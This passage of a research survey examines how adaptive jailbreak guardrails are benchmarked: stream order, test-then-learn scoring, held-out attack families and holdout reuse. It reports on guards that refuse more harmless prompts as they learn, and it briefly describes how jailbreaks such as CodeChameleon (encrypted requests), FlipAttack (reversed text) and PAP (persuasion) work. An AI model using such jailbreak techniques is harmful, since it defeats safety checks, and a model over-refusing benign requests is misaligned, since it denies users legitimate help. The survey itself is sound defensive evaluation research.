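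Hammoud and colleagues showed how large the effect can be with a classifier that repeats the label of the previous photograph, without using the picture itself. On the landmark stream, it was right 50% of the time among 10,788 possible landmarks, presumably because people upload several pictures of the same place in a row. Random guessing would be right 0.01% of the time. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues call this kind of rule a persistent classifier in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (2014), and recommend it as a baseline for any stream whose successive items are related. Bifet et al. showed in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (2013) that a naive classifier that used only the order of the data outperformed many of the leading stream classifiers of the time on real data.

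A guardrail benchmark can easily have the same flaw. Suppose blocks of 20 attacks alternate with blocks of 20 harmless prompts, and the guard learns the true label after each prompt. A guard that gives each prompt the true label of the one before it would be wrong only on the first prompt of each block. It would block 95% of the attacks and allow 95% of the harmless prompts without reading them. If we shuffled the same prompts, both figures would drop to about 50%.

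Hammoud and colleagues propose scoring the learner on items further ahead. They choose the smallest gap at which the picture-blind classifier's performance falls nearly to chance. Several methods that scored high on the very next items did much worse on this measure, and the methods that retained old knowledge did best. A guardrail test could likewise skip past the current burst of similar attacks before scoring the guardrail again.

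Order also matters for current language-model agents, although the evidence comes from ordinary tasks rather than attacks. The memory system in *LifeMem* (2026), running on GPT-4o-mini, scored 44.1 when tasks from the same scenario arrived together and 39.6 when they came in random order. The random-order score rose to 41.6 when the system held back its experiences and stored them in small batches by task type.

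*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five self-improving methods on the same tasks in three shuffled orders. With one of them, a memory system called A-Mem, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 50.0% of 50 telecom customer-service tasks, with a spread of ±36.2 points across the three runs. On software-engineering tasks, the spread was only ±1.2 points. Some of the variation on the telecom tasks probably came from chance in the answers of the model and the simulated customer, but a single run would still have been nearly useless. Researchers who publish tests of adaptive guardrails should therefore run them in several orders and report the spread alongside the mean.

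### A guard that starts with an empty memory

Hu and Hooi's rule memory, published in August 2026, is a good example because they describe their protocol unusually clearly. They apply each of four attack methods to the 520 harmful requests in the public benchmark AdvBench, and each method gets its own stream and a fresh memory.

When a prompt arrives, one call to a language model names the attack's wrapper or labels the prompt benign. The system then retrieves up to two matching rules, and a second call decides whether to refuse outright, refuse softly or answer. If the system's own judge finds the answer harmful and the prompt was not labeled benign, the system writes a new rule. It keeps at most four rules per kind of wrapper. A different model, GPT-4o-mini, grades the answers for the published ASR, so the system does not learn from the same judge that scores it. However, both judges follow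 the same grading instructions and could make some of the same mistakes.

Hu and Hooi conclude that "there is no leakage from the evaluation set into the memory". This is true in the sense that matters for substitution bias, because the guard judges each prompt using only rules from earlier prompts. But it is literally false, because every rule in the memory comes from the evaluation set. After a few failures, the memory contains a description of the wrapper that all the remaining prompts share. This is fair if the claim is that the guard quickly learns a recurring attack. For a claim about unfamiliar attacks, only the prompts before the first rule are relevant, and the guard has learned nothing at that point. Since each stream starts afresh, the main results also don't test whether rules from one attack method help against another.

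Knowledge of the test attacks could also reach the defense through its fixed instructions. Although the memory starts empty, the call that decides on refusals already has instructions to refuse outright when a request asks for "decryption/restoration of hidden malicious intent". CodeChameleon, one of the four attacks, works by encrypting the harmful request and having the model decrypt it. The instruction takes effect only once some rule has matched, so it can't block the first attack, but it may make the first rule more effective than it would be against a wrapper the designers had not thought of. There is little sign that the designers tuned the settings to the test, since changing the number of retrieved rules from two to one, or the limit per wrapper from four to two, made almost no difference.

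The guarantee applies only loosely because the prompts came in a fixed order instead of being drawn at random. This is probably a minor problem here. The rules concern the wrapper, which is the same throughout, so the order of the harmful topics should matter less than it would for a guard that learned topics.

A more serious limitation is that the streams contain only attacks. A guard that refused every prompt after the first successful attack would have an ASR of 0.2%, better than Hu and Hooi's 1.4% for CodeChameleon on Qwen2.5-7B. Their separate tests show that their guard does not refuse every prompt, since accuracy on the same model fell only from 68.7% to 66.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 71.8% to 70.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

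But refusals did increase on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The system refused 3.6% of them with an empty memory and 9.6% with the rules from all four attacks. Hu and Hooi attribute the increase to the classifier rather than the growing memory, because the classifier mistakes phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. I don't find this convincing, because those mistakes cause extra refusals only when the memory holds rules for them to trigger. An operator would see the refusal rate rise as the guard learned, whichever component was at fault.

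### How the length of the stream sets the score

Hu and Hooi's attack success rates for CodeChameleon, 57.0% without a defense and 1.4% with theirs, are averages over the whole stream. Suppose the model is undefended for the first 20 prompts, which succeed 57% of the time, and every later prompt fails. The expected number of successes is then 11.4 however long the stream is, so the average success rate falls as the test gets longer.

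| Prompts in the stream | Expected successes | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.4 | 57.0% |
| 100 | 11.4 | 11.4% |
| 520 | 11.4 | 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 11.4 | 0.6% |

The guard is the same in every row. If the ASR is *a* for the first *m* prompts and *b* afterward, the average over *T* prompts is *b* + *m*(*a* − *b*)/*T*. The second term is the increase in average ASR from the prompts scored before the guard has learned. A tester can shrink it toward zero by adding more prompts from the same family.

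This also affects comparisons between guards. Hu and Hooi tested AegisLLM, which keeps no memory between requests, and 4% of the CodeChameleon attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded against it. Against their own rule-memory guard, 1.4% succeeded, or about seven attacks. If all seven came early, their guard would have had the higher ASR on any stream shorter than 175 prompts. With the DeepInception attack, AegisLLM had the lower ASR even over the full stream, at 1% against 3.5%. Which guard is better therefore depends partly on how often the operator expects to see the same attack, but the benchmark result depends on the number of prompts, which wasn't chosen to match that expectation.

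If the first rule had covered the whole family, about one attack would have succeeded, or 0.2%. Instead, seven did. Without any defense, 57% of attacks succeed, so about 12 prompts would produce seven successes. Either the first few rules failed to cover the wrapper, or some attacks got through much later, after the memory seemed complete. The 1.4% average is consistent with both explanations, though the second would worry an operator far more.

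### What a curve shows

A curve of attack successes over time would settle the question, but Hu and Hooi report such curves, in rounds of 20 prompts, for Gemini 3 Flash and not for Qwen2.5-7B. The Gemini curve is weak evidence for CodeChameleon, because that attack succeeded against the undefended model only 5.1% of the time. Even with no defense, we would expect about one success in the first round, and there would be a 35% chance of seeing none. The curves for DeepInception and ReNeLLM are better evidence of learning, because those attacks succeeded more than a quarter of the time without a defense.

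The published average ASR for Gemini is 0.1% on three of the four attacks. One success in 520 prompts is already 0.19%, so a single run over 520 prompts with any success can't produce these averages. Yet Hu and Hooi say that the guard learned from its failures in the first round, and that the averages and the curve come from the same run. Perhaps they averaged several runs, or the guard's own judge flagged answers that GPT-4o-mini rated harmless, so the guard learned without a counted success. The paper doesn't say which happened, but the number of successes in each round would have let readers tell.

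A useful record of a test-then-learn run therefore includes the number of successful attacks before the guard adapts, the number of prompts it needs to adapt, and the ASR afterward. The first figure estimates how many harmful answers the operator should expect each time a similar new attack appears. Unlike the average, it doesn't shrink when someone adds more prompts to the end of the stream. To keep early failures from obscuring the guard's current performance, the tester can calculate the later ASR over only the last hundred prompts or so, or give older results steadily less weight.

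Short rounds are noisy, however. A guard with a true ASR of 14% would have no successful attacks in a round of 20 about 5% of the time. Longer stretches are much more informative. Suppose the last 500 of 520 prompts all fail, and the log shows no change to the memory during that stretch. Those 500 prompts then amount to a frozen test of the final guard against a known family. For a guard chosen in advance, no successes in 500 would put the true ASR below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Here, the memory stopped changing because the attacks stopped working, so the results determined which version was tested. A run of 500 could have started at any of 21 points in the stream, and allowing for all of them raises the limit to 1.2%, which is still a strong result for that family.

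The tester can also run separate tests during the stream. *Neuromem* (2026), a test framework for the memories of language models, runs its evaluations at fixed intervals, for example after every 20% of the stream, as well as at the end. For a guardrail, this would mean saving a copy at each interval, switching off the copy's learning, and testing it on attacks and harmless prompts from outside the stream. If some of those attacks come from families that the stream never contains, the results show whether the guardrail is getting better at resisting jailbreaks in general or only the kind it is currently seeing.

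## How large is the inflation in the experiments so far?

No published study appears to have scored one guardrail under all four protocols: re-scoring, test-then-learn, a frozen test on known families and a frozen test on new ones. We therefore have to estimate the inflation from experiments that each cover part of it. The fullest measurements come from Choi and colleagues' tests of Membrane, their memory-based guard. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time on average when the guard's memory included their family, and 23.5% when it did not.

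### Splitting the gap

Suppose a frozen guard has an ASR of *R* on prompts it has already learned from, *K* on new prompts from families it knows, and *N* on new families. The gap between the most flattering score and the most demanding one has two parts:

*N* − *R* = (*K* − *R*) + (*N* − *K*).

The difference *K* − *R* comes from remembering particular prompts, and *N* − *K* comes from knowing particular families. Citing *R* as evidence about new attacks overstates the guard's robustness by *N* − *R*, the sum of the two. Citing *K* overstates it by *N* − *K*. If the guard then learns from a live stream of the new family, its ASR on that family should fall from *N* to a lower value, *O*. The difference *N* − *O* is the online gain.

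Choi and colleagues measured *K*, *N* and *O* for the same guard, though with different amounts of stored experience. AdaptiveGuard's held-out test gives only *K*. None of the guardrail papers discussed so far reports both *R* and a matching *K*, so the effect of remembering particular prompts is the least documented part of the gap. That effect, *K* − *R*, can't exceed *K*, because *R* can't be negative. Once Membrane knows FlipAttack, its ASR on new FlipAttack prompts is 0.0%, so remembering particular prompts can't lower it further. For the persuasion attack PAP, the corresponding ASR is 22.3%, so re-scoring could make the guard look up to 22 points better.

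### Membrane on known and withheld attacks

Choi and colleagues split their data by harmful request. They used 80 of HarmBench's 400 requests to build the memory and the other 320 for testing. For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that use tools, they used 32 to build the memory and 176 for testing. They then disguised the requests with six attacks. For example, FlipAttack reverses letters or words, ReNeLLM hides a request inside a task such as completing code, and PAP rewrites a request with persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. Each harmful request also had a harmless counterpart.

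The main results come from a frozen memory tested on requests that were not used to build it. No harmful request appeared on both sides of the split, but the same attack methods did, so these results measure *K*. In a separate experiment, the memory was built from five attacks and tested on a sixth, first frozen and then on a live stream. The attack success rates on HarmBench were as follows.

| Attack | In memory, frozen | Withheld, frozen | Withheld, end of live stream |
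|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 16.0% | 17.2% | 16.4% |
| PAP | 22.3% | 46.6% | 27.0% |
| TAP | 8.2% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.3% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| FlipAttack | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 20.5% | 32.8% | 20.7% |
| Mean | 11.2% | 23.5% | 12.7% |

The gap between the first two columns ranges from 1 point for PAIR to 24 points for PAP. PAIR's gap is probably small because the memory still contained TAP, a closely related attack.

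Part of the gap also comes from the smaller size of the withheld-attack memories. The AgentHarm results give a rough estimate of how much. The main memory there came from 32 harmful requests and gave a mean F1 of 77.4 across the six attacks, while the withheld-attack memories came from 8 requests and gave 68.8. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues enlarged a memory from 8 requests to 32 without withholding any attack, and F1 rose by 3.4 points. So perhaps 3 of the roughly 9 points are due to the smaller memory and the rest to the missing attack.

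In a third experiment, Choi and colleagues measured transfer between individual attacks by filling a memory from only one attack, freezing it, and testing it on all of them. On HarmBench, F1 averaged 92.8 when the test used the same attack and 80.8 when it used a different one. On AgentHarm, the figures were 79.0 and 69.5. They describe this as retaining 87% and 88% of the original F1, which sounds like nearly complete transfer.

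But in a separate test, the same guard with no memory still had an F1 of 60.5 on HarmBench and 71.5 on AgentHarm. Compared with those scores, learning about an attack added about 32 points on HarmBench, and about 20 of those carried over to other attacks. On AgentHarm, a memory built from a different attack did no better than no memory. This comparison is approximate because the no-memory averages include undisguised requests, which are probably easier to recognize. Even so, I think the share of the gain that transferred on HarmBench is closer to two-thirds than to 87%, and I see little evidence of transfer on AgentHarm.

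Some results were also weaker than the averages suggest. A memory built from FlipAttack did poorly against PAP on HarmBench, and on AgentHarm every other attack's memory did poorly against PAP. That makes sense, since learning to recognize reversed text does little to help a guard recognize persuasive prose.

### What the guard learns from a live stream

In the live streams, Choi and colleagues sent the guard the withheld attack's test prompts and their harmless counterparts in random order, and let it learn after each decision. They ran 15 orders on HarmBench and 8 on AgentHarm. The ASR for PAP fell from 46.6% to 27.0% on HarmBench and from 73.9% to 34.5% on AgentHarm. The lower figures cover only the last part of each stream, so they leave out the early failures.

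There are good reasons to think the gains are real learning. The frozen comparison started from the same memory, no request appeared twice, and the guard judged each prompt before learning from it. The feedback came from a reviewing model without access to the benchmark's labels. Replacing its verdicts with the true labels changed the final F1 on HarmBench by at most 1.6 points for any attack, so the guard didn't depend on perfect feedback.

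On AgentHarm, the guard ended the PAP stream with a lower ASR than the main frozen memory, 34.5% against 53.2%. Choi and colleagues explain that the guard had by then learned from up to 176 live examples of PAP, more than the main memory had received. They add that this is not leakage, which is correct for a claim about PAP. The 34.5% is the relevant figure for an operator who expects a long run of PAP attacks.

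That figure is the wrong one for the next attack, however, because the guard has no examples of a new technique when it first appears. The frozen test on a withheld attack imitates this situation. For an attack as unfamiliar as PAP was, the best available forecast is therefore 46.6% on HarmBench and 73.9% on AgentHarm. Learning from the PAP stream might also have helped the guard against other attacks, but the experiments don't show whether it did, because each of the 12 streams started again from a five-attack memory and tested only one attack. Finding out would require freezing the guard after the PAP stream and testing it on a seventh attack family.

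The guard also refused more harmless prompts by the end of 11 of the 12 streams. Averaged over the six attacks, the false refusal rate rose from 3.4% to 4.5% on HarmBench and from 6.4% to 13.8% on AgentHarm. Some of the fall in ASR may therefore come from refusing more prompts of every kind. It can't all come from that, because F1 counts both missed attacks and false refusals, and it rose by more than sampling error in 11 streams. A fairer test would be to tighten the frozen guard until it refused as many harmless prompts as the online one, then compare their ASRs.

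The false refusal rates may be lower than they would be in deployment, because each attack in the stream came with a matching harmless request. A deployed guard would have to find or invent such a request. When Choi and colleagues removed the paired learning from Membrane in a frozen test on HarmBench, false refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3%.

The harmless HarmBench prompts were also easy to recognize as harmless. Three of the researchers rated how harmful a sample of them looked, and the mean was 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. On OR-Bench-Hard, an outside set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the frozen guard refused 33.5% with the memory and 56.9% without it. The memory still helped, but someone who had seen only the HarmBench results would expect a refusal rate far below 33.5%.

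### When the gap appears in false refusals

Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard's underlying model, Qwen3-8B, on the same five-attack data and tested it on the withheld attack. Its mean ASR was 0.9%, compared with 12.7% for Membrane at the end of the live streams. Judged on attacks alone, the fine-tuned guard would seem to stop nearly all attacks from new families.

But it refused 17.5–20.4% of the harmless prompts in those tests, while fine-tuned guards tested on attacks from their training data refused 0.3–12.5%. On the outside sets, the guards trained on five attacks refused 52.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 94.1% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. Choi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the model more likely to refuse in general, without teaching it to recognize the withheld attack. A guard faced with an unfamiliar attack can thus let it through or refuse too many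 harmless prompts, and an estimate of inflation based only on ASR would not include the second problem.

### Variants of familiar attacks

*Rapid Response* (November 2024) contains an older, simpler comparison. The researchers gave their system one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these and on harmless prompts. They tested the result on new harmful requests, first with the same strategies and then with altered versions. For example, the training attacks included a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and the altered version used Morse code. Another alteration added an instruction to begin the answer with "Understood". The training set and the two test sets each used 100 different requests.

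The ASR fell by an average of 99.6% on the familiar strategies and 93.6% on the altered ones. That left 0.4% and 6.4% of the original ASR, so the altered attacks kept about 16 times as much of their original success. *Rapid Response* gives the same results as reductions of more than 240-fold and more than 15-fold, which make the gap look larger than the percentage reductions do.

The altered attacks fall between known and new families. The guard had seen an example of all six strategies, so the experiment doesn't measure how well it would defend against a new one. It would probably have reduced the success rate of a completely new strategy by less.

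The robustness that carried over also depended on how the defense learned. The researchers tried four other methods. In one, a language model wrote regular expressions, which are rules for matching text. After one example per strategy, these rules cut the ASR on the familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their advantage on the altered attacks than fine-tuning did. Testing only on familiar attacks would therefore have overstated the rules' usefulness.

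*Rapid Response* has a similar problem with harmless prompts, because it trained the defenses on ordinary user requests from the WildChat dataset and measured false refusals on the same dataset. The researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuned guard's low refusal rate may partly reflect its adjustment to WildChat.

### Fixed guardrails on public and new prompts

A guardrail can be much less accurate on new prompts than on public ones even if it never learns during a test. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten fixed guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

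Young suggests that the models' training data may have included the public prompts. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which make up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts and 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allowed everything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 31 points without any contamination.

But the mix of prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard's result. Its public score means it classified about 1,183 prompts correctly. Even if it allowed all 500 harmless ones, it must have caught at least 683 of the 800 harmful ones, or 85%. It classified only 49 of the new prompts correctly, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 36%. Its detection rate therefore fell by at least 49 percentage points.

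The rest of the gap reflects a mixture of unfamiliarity and difficulty. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as academic research or corporate work, while much of the public set consists of jailbreaks that people shared in 2022 and 2023. The new prompts might be harder for any guardrail, whatever its training data. A tester could separate the two explanations by writing new prompts in the old styles and checking whether the gap persists.

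A guardrail with a small gap isn't necessarily good. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, for example, was one of two models that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

Young's results give reason not to attribute every gap between an adaptive guardrail's performance on familiar and new attacks to learning after release. An adaptive guard usually contains a fixed model with its own blind spots, and the new attacks may be harder. Running the same guard on both sets of attacks with learning switched off from the start provides a control. Any gap in this control comes from something other than adaptation.

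### Evidence from agents that learn ordinary tasks

The guardrail papers don't compare results on repeated prompts with results on new ones, but work on self-evolving agents does. These agents store experience from earlier tasks, much as an adaptive guard stores experience from earlier attacks. Their results apply to guards only by analogy. A medical agent has to find one diagnosis among many, whereas a guard only has to decide whether to block, and a single rule about a wrapper can cover hundreds of attacks. Guards may therefore generalize better than these agents.

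*MEDEVOEVAL* (Zhang, 2026) had a language model act as a doctor in simulated consultations. After each case, a second model compared the diagnosis with the reference answer and could write short rules into a memory. The doctor went through the same 500 cases several times. It diagnosed 9.2% correctly without a memory, 13.6% on its first pass with one, 27.6% on the second and 34.2% on the third.

Zhang also tested the memory from the third pass on 200 new cases. Accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 26.0% without a memory. The gain was 25.0 points on the repeated cases and 3.5 on the new ones. The 3.5-point gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the doctor needed fewer steps per case.

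On the first pass, the doctor had not yet seen most of the cases, and it gained 4.4 points, close to its gain on new cases. The large improvement began only when the cases were repeated. A larger memory can't easily explain that improvement, since the doctor had its largest memory when it was tested on the new cases. More likely, it was retrieving rules that came from the same case it was being tested on.

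The size of the difference is less certain. The new cases were easier, as the no-memory scores of 26.0% and 9.2% show, so the two gains start from different levels. The memory also kept growing during the test on new cases. Zhang acknowledges this, and also that the repeated-pass gains combine repeated exposure with accumulated memory.

A stream score can exceed a held-out score even when no task repeats. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several memory systems through streams in which each task appeared once, then tested the final memories on other tasks. One stream came from APIBench, which asks a model to choose the right programming interface for a request. On that stream, a system called G-Memory raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 64.5% to 80.8%. On 120 held-out tasks, the model scored 67.5% with G-Memory and 67.8% without memory.

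The protocol can add to the gap. Another system, ExpeL-MT, was allowed up to three tries at each stream task, and it gained 17.5 points on the stream and 5.5 on the held-out tasks. A version limited to one try gained 6.1 points on the stream and lost 1.1 on the held-out tasks. If a guardrail may reconsider a prompt after a failed defense, it would need the same number of attempts in both tests for the scores to be comparable.

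Stream scores aren't always inflated. On engineering questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, G-Memory gained 1.2 points on the stream and 7.3 on held-out questions. Dong and colleagues used only 96 held-out questions, so the difference is imprecise, but it is a reason not to subtract the same amount for inflation from every stream score. Learning can also lower a stream score. In tests by Yan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 45.8% across six benchmarks without learning. With AutoSkill, a system that stores reusable skills, it averaged 42.8%, even when it learned each benchmark separately.

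When the agent is tested also matters. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents through streams of tasks arranged in blocks of 50 related tasks. They froze a copy of the agent after each block and tested it on held-out tasks of every type in the stream. By the end of the streams, the three learning methods had improved success by an average of only 3.7, 2.5 and 1.4 points.

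Some of the earlier gains had been much larger. In one stream, the first block taught agents to ask users for missing information, and the second contained requests with nothing missing. GEPA, a method that rewrites part of the agent's instructions, improved success on the first type by 15.5 points immediately after its block, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second. Chen and colleagues attribute such losses to all tasks sharing one set of instructions, which lets later edits overwrite earlier ones. A guardrail with a single set of rules could lose protection in the same way, and testing it right after it learned a family would not reveal the loss.

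*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies perhaps the closest parallel to a guard that learns from attacks it missed. Its agents learned only from tasks they had failed, without being told the correct answers or even that they had failed. After each update, the agents retried the tasks that had led to it and solved some of them. Frozen copies tested on unseen tasks improved little, and some got worse. The pattern also held in streams of 800 tasks.

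Incorrect lessons were only part of the problem. When the researchers checked the stored experience by hand and kept only what was correct, success on the original tasks improved modestly in all five setups, but in four of them the score on unseen tasks was still no better than with no experience. The lessons were often tied to particular steps of the original task. Agents that learned from successful attempts did better on new tasks. The corresponding mistake for a guardrail would be to conclude that an update will block the next attack because it blocks the one that prompted it.

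### The measured gaps

The table lists the gaps in points and the protocol behind each score. Averaging the gaps would be meaningless because they compare different things on different scales. Several also reflect differences in difficulty or memory size. The last three rows are analogies from outside safety.

| Study and system | Measure | More favorable test | Stricter test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
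| Choi and colleagues, Membrane on HarmBench | F1 | 92.8 (frozen, same attack) | 80.8 (frozen, different attack) | 12.0 |
| Choi and colleagues, Membrane on AgentHarm | F1 | 79.0 (frozen, same attack) | 69.5 (frozen, different attack) | 9.5 |
| Choi and colleagues, PAP on HarmBench | ASR | 27.0% (end of live stream) | 46.6% (frozen, attack withheld) | 19.6 |
| Choi and colleagues, PAP on AgentHarm | ASR | 34.5% (end of live stream) | 73.9% (frozen, attack withheld) | 39.4 |
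| *Rapid Response*, fine-tuned guard | Reduction in ASR | 99.6% (known strategies, new requests) | 93.6% (altered strategies, new requests) | 6.0 |
| Young, Qwen3Guard-8B, no learning | Accuracy | 91.0% (public prompts) | 33.8% (new prompts) | 57.2 |
| Zhang, medical agent | Gain in accuracy | 25.0 points (third pass over the same cases) | 3.5 points (new cases, memory still learning) | 21.5 |
| Dong and colleagues, G-Memory on APIBench | Gain in accuracy | 16.3 points (test-then-learn stream) | −0.3 points (final memory, held-out tasks) | 16.6 |
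| Chen and colleagues, GEPA on requests with missing information | Gain in success rate | 15.5 points (frozen, just after learning the task type) | 2.5 points (frozen, after learning another type) | 13.0 |

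## What happens to a hidden test set that is consulted again and again?

Developers who choose between versions of a guard by their test scores end up with an inflated score, even if no guard learns from the prompts. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't prevent this, because each score still influences the next version. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes this pattern in machine learning competitions, where a team's public score can keep improving while its model's true performance does not.

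Adaptive data analysis studies how quickly this happens and how to slow it down. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) set out the standard problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. Someone holds *n* items drawn independently at random from a population. An analyst asks for the population average of some quantity, receives an answer based on the *n* items, and may use it to choose the next question. The goal is for every answer to be close to the true average. For a guardrail, the quantity could be 1 if a given version blocks a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, so each new version is a new question.

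### Questions chosen in advance

If the analyst chooses all the questions before seeing any answers, a small test set can answer a huge number of them. For a single question, the chance that the average over *n* items misses the truth by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2*n*ε²), the same limit that applied to streams. For *k* questions, the chance that at least one answer misses is at most *k* times as large. To keep that chance below δ, the test needs

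*n* = ln(2*k*/δ)/(2ε²).

For answers within 5 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, this gives 738 items for one question, 1,797 for 200 questions and about 3,500 for a million.

The argument fails when questions depend on earlier answers. For any one question, only a small fraction of possible test sets give a misleading answer. But an analyst who has seen some answers knows something about this test set, and can use that knowledge to find a question for which this set gives a misleading answer.

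### How random guesses can score 64%

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple way to exploit repeated access to a hidden test set. In an easily calculated version, a test has 1,000 hidden labels, each "harmful" or "harmless" with equal probability. The analyst knows nothing about them and submits 200 lists of coin-flip guesses.

A list gets about 500 labels right, with a standard deviation of √1,000/2 = 15.8 labels, or 1.58 percentage points. If a list scores below 50%, the analyst reverses all its answers, which turns 49% into 51%. A normally distributed quantity is on average 0.798 standard deviations from its mean, so after this step the average list scores 50 + 0.798 × 1.58 = 51.26%.

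The analyst then combines the 200 lists by majority vote. Each list is right on any one label with probability 0.5126, independently of the others, so the expected number of correct votes is 102.52, with a standard deviation of √200/2 = 7.07. The majority is wrong only if the count falls below 100, which is 2.52/7.07 ≈ 0.36 standard deviations below the mean. The chance of that is 36%, so the vote scores about 64% on the hidden labels. It scores 50% on new data because the lists are still coin flips.

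None of the original 200 answers needs to be badly wrong. The formula for fixed questions puts all of them within 6.7 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Even the best list scores only about 55% after the reversals. Only the 201st answer has a large error, because it is the only one whose question depends on earlier answers.

The vote's advantage is roughly √(*k*/*n*)/π for *k* lists, as long as *k* is well below *n*. To keep it under ε, the test needs about *k*/(π²ε²) items, which is 8,100 for 200 lists and a 5-point limit. Doubling the number of lists doubles the number of items needed. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) gives the same comparison in general form. For fixed questions, *n* must grow like log(*k*)/ε², but for adaptive ones it must grow like *k*/ε² if the answers are plain averages.

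Scoring the vote on new data solves the problem. If the analyst uses 500 of the labels to decide which lists to reverse and the other 500 to score the vote, the result is 50%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. But this requires a fresh set for every round in which answers influence the next questions. The methods below are meant to get more rounds out of one set.

### Counting the bits of feedback

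The analyst in this example used only whether each list scored above or below half, which is one bit of feedback per list, or 200 bits in total. But 200 bits can select any of 2²⁰⁰ different votes, so many that some fit the hidden labels well by chance.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turn this observation into a guarantee. If the analyst receives *b* bits before choosing the final question, that question can take at most 2ᵇ forms. Each form has at most a 2 exp(−2*n*ε²) chance of a misleading answer, so the total chance is at most 2ᵇ times as large. Setting the total equal to δ gives the margin of error for the final score:

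ε = √((*b* ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2*n*)).

The table applies the formula to a test with 1,000 items and 95% confidence.

| Feedback before the final score | Bits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.3 points |
| 200 pass-or-fail tests, stopping at the first pass | 7.7 | 6.7 points |
| One exact score | 10 | 7.3 points |
| One score for each of ten attack families, 100 prompts each | 67 | 16 points |
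| Twenty scores rounded to the nearest 5 points | 88 | 18 points |
| 200 pass-or-fail tests without stopping | 200 | 27 points |

The margins are worst-case limits. The vote used 200 bits and gained 14 points, about half of what the formula allows.

Limiting answers to "pass" or "fail" is not enough by itself, as the two pass-or-fail rows show. An analyst who stops at the first pass learns only where that pass occurred, so 200 tests have just 201 possible outcomes. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) bases a testing procedure on this. An analyst may propose up to *s* hypotheses, learns only whether each one passes, and must stop after *m* passes. If a false hypothesis has at most a probability *p* of passing a single test, the chance of accepting any false hypothesis is at most *s*ᵐ*p*. The procedure suits someone looking for one good guard, but they won't learn how good the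 failed ones were.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt use the same kind of counting for leaderboards. Their mechanism, the Ladder, records the lowest error rate so far. When a team submits a model, the Ladder computes the model's error rate on the hidden data. If this rate is lower than the record by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old record again.

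Suppose the opening record is 50% and the step is 5 points. The scores of the random lists vary by only about 1.6 points, so the chance that any of the 200 changes the display is 13%. The analyst usually learns nothing about which lists to reverse, and the vote stays at 50%.

Since an error rate can't fall below zero, only a limited number of submissions can set a record. The full history of the leaderboard is therefore a short list of record-setting submissions and their scores, and the number of bits needed to write it down grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Suppose the organizers set the record at 70% correct before anyone submits, and records rise in 5-point steps. There can be at most six new records, and after 200 submissions the history takes up to 37 bits. At 37 bits, the margin on 1,000 items is 12 points.

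With a well-chosen step, the Ladder's worst-case error grows like (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), compared with √(*k*/*n*) for a leaderboard that publishes every score. The guarantee covers only the best result so far, so a developer would not learn whether a change made the guard two points worse.

Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder with no fixed step, which requires an improvement larger than the estimated sampling error. When they ran their voting attack on 4,000 hidden labels, a standard leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition. The ranking was almost identical to the official one, so the restricted feedback did little harm there.

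The method assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if a participant has *M* accounts, the number of test items needed grows in proportion to *M*. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents another attack on earlier leaderboard algorithms and an algorithm that resists it better.

### Noisy answers

Another approach is to answer every question but add random noise. Suppose each score in the voting example carries noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The analyst now often reverses the wrong lists, so the average list scores 50.4% instead of 51.3%. The vote scores 54% instead of 64%, and the analyst would need about 2,200 lists rather than 200 to get back to 64%. The noise also makes each answer less precise, so the person running the test has to balance that error against the error from overfitting.

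Differential privacy can be used to calculate that balance. Researchers developed it to publish statistics about a group without revealing anyone's personal data. A randomized procedure is differentially private if replacing any one item in its data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^γ, where γ is small. A looser version also allows a tiny additional change. Later processing preserves this property, so if a team sees the hidden prompts only through differentially private scores, the guard it builds from those scores is differentially private too.

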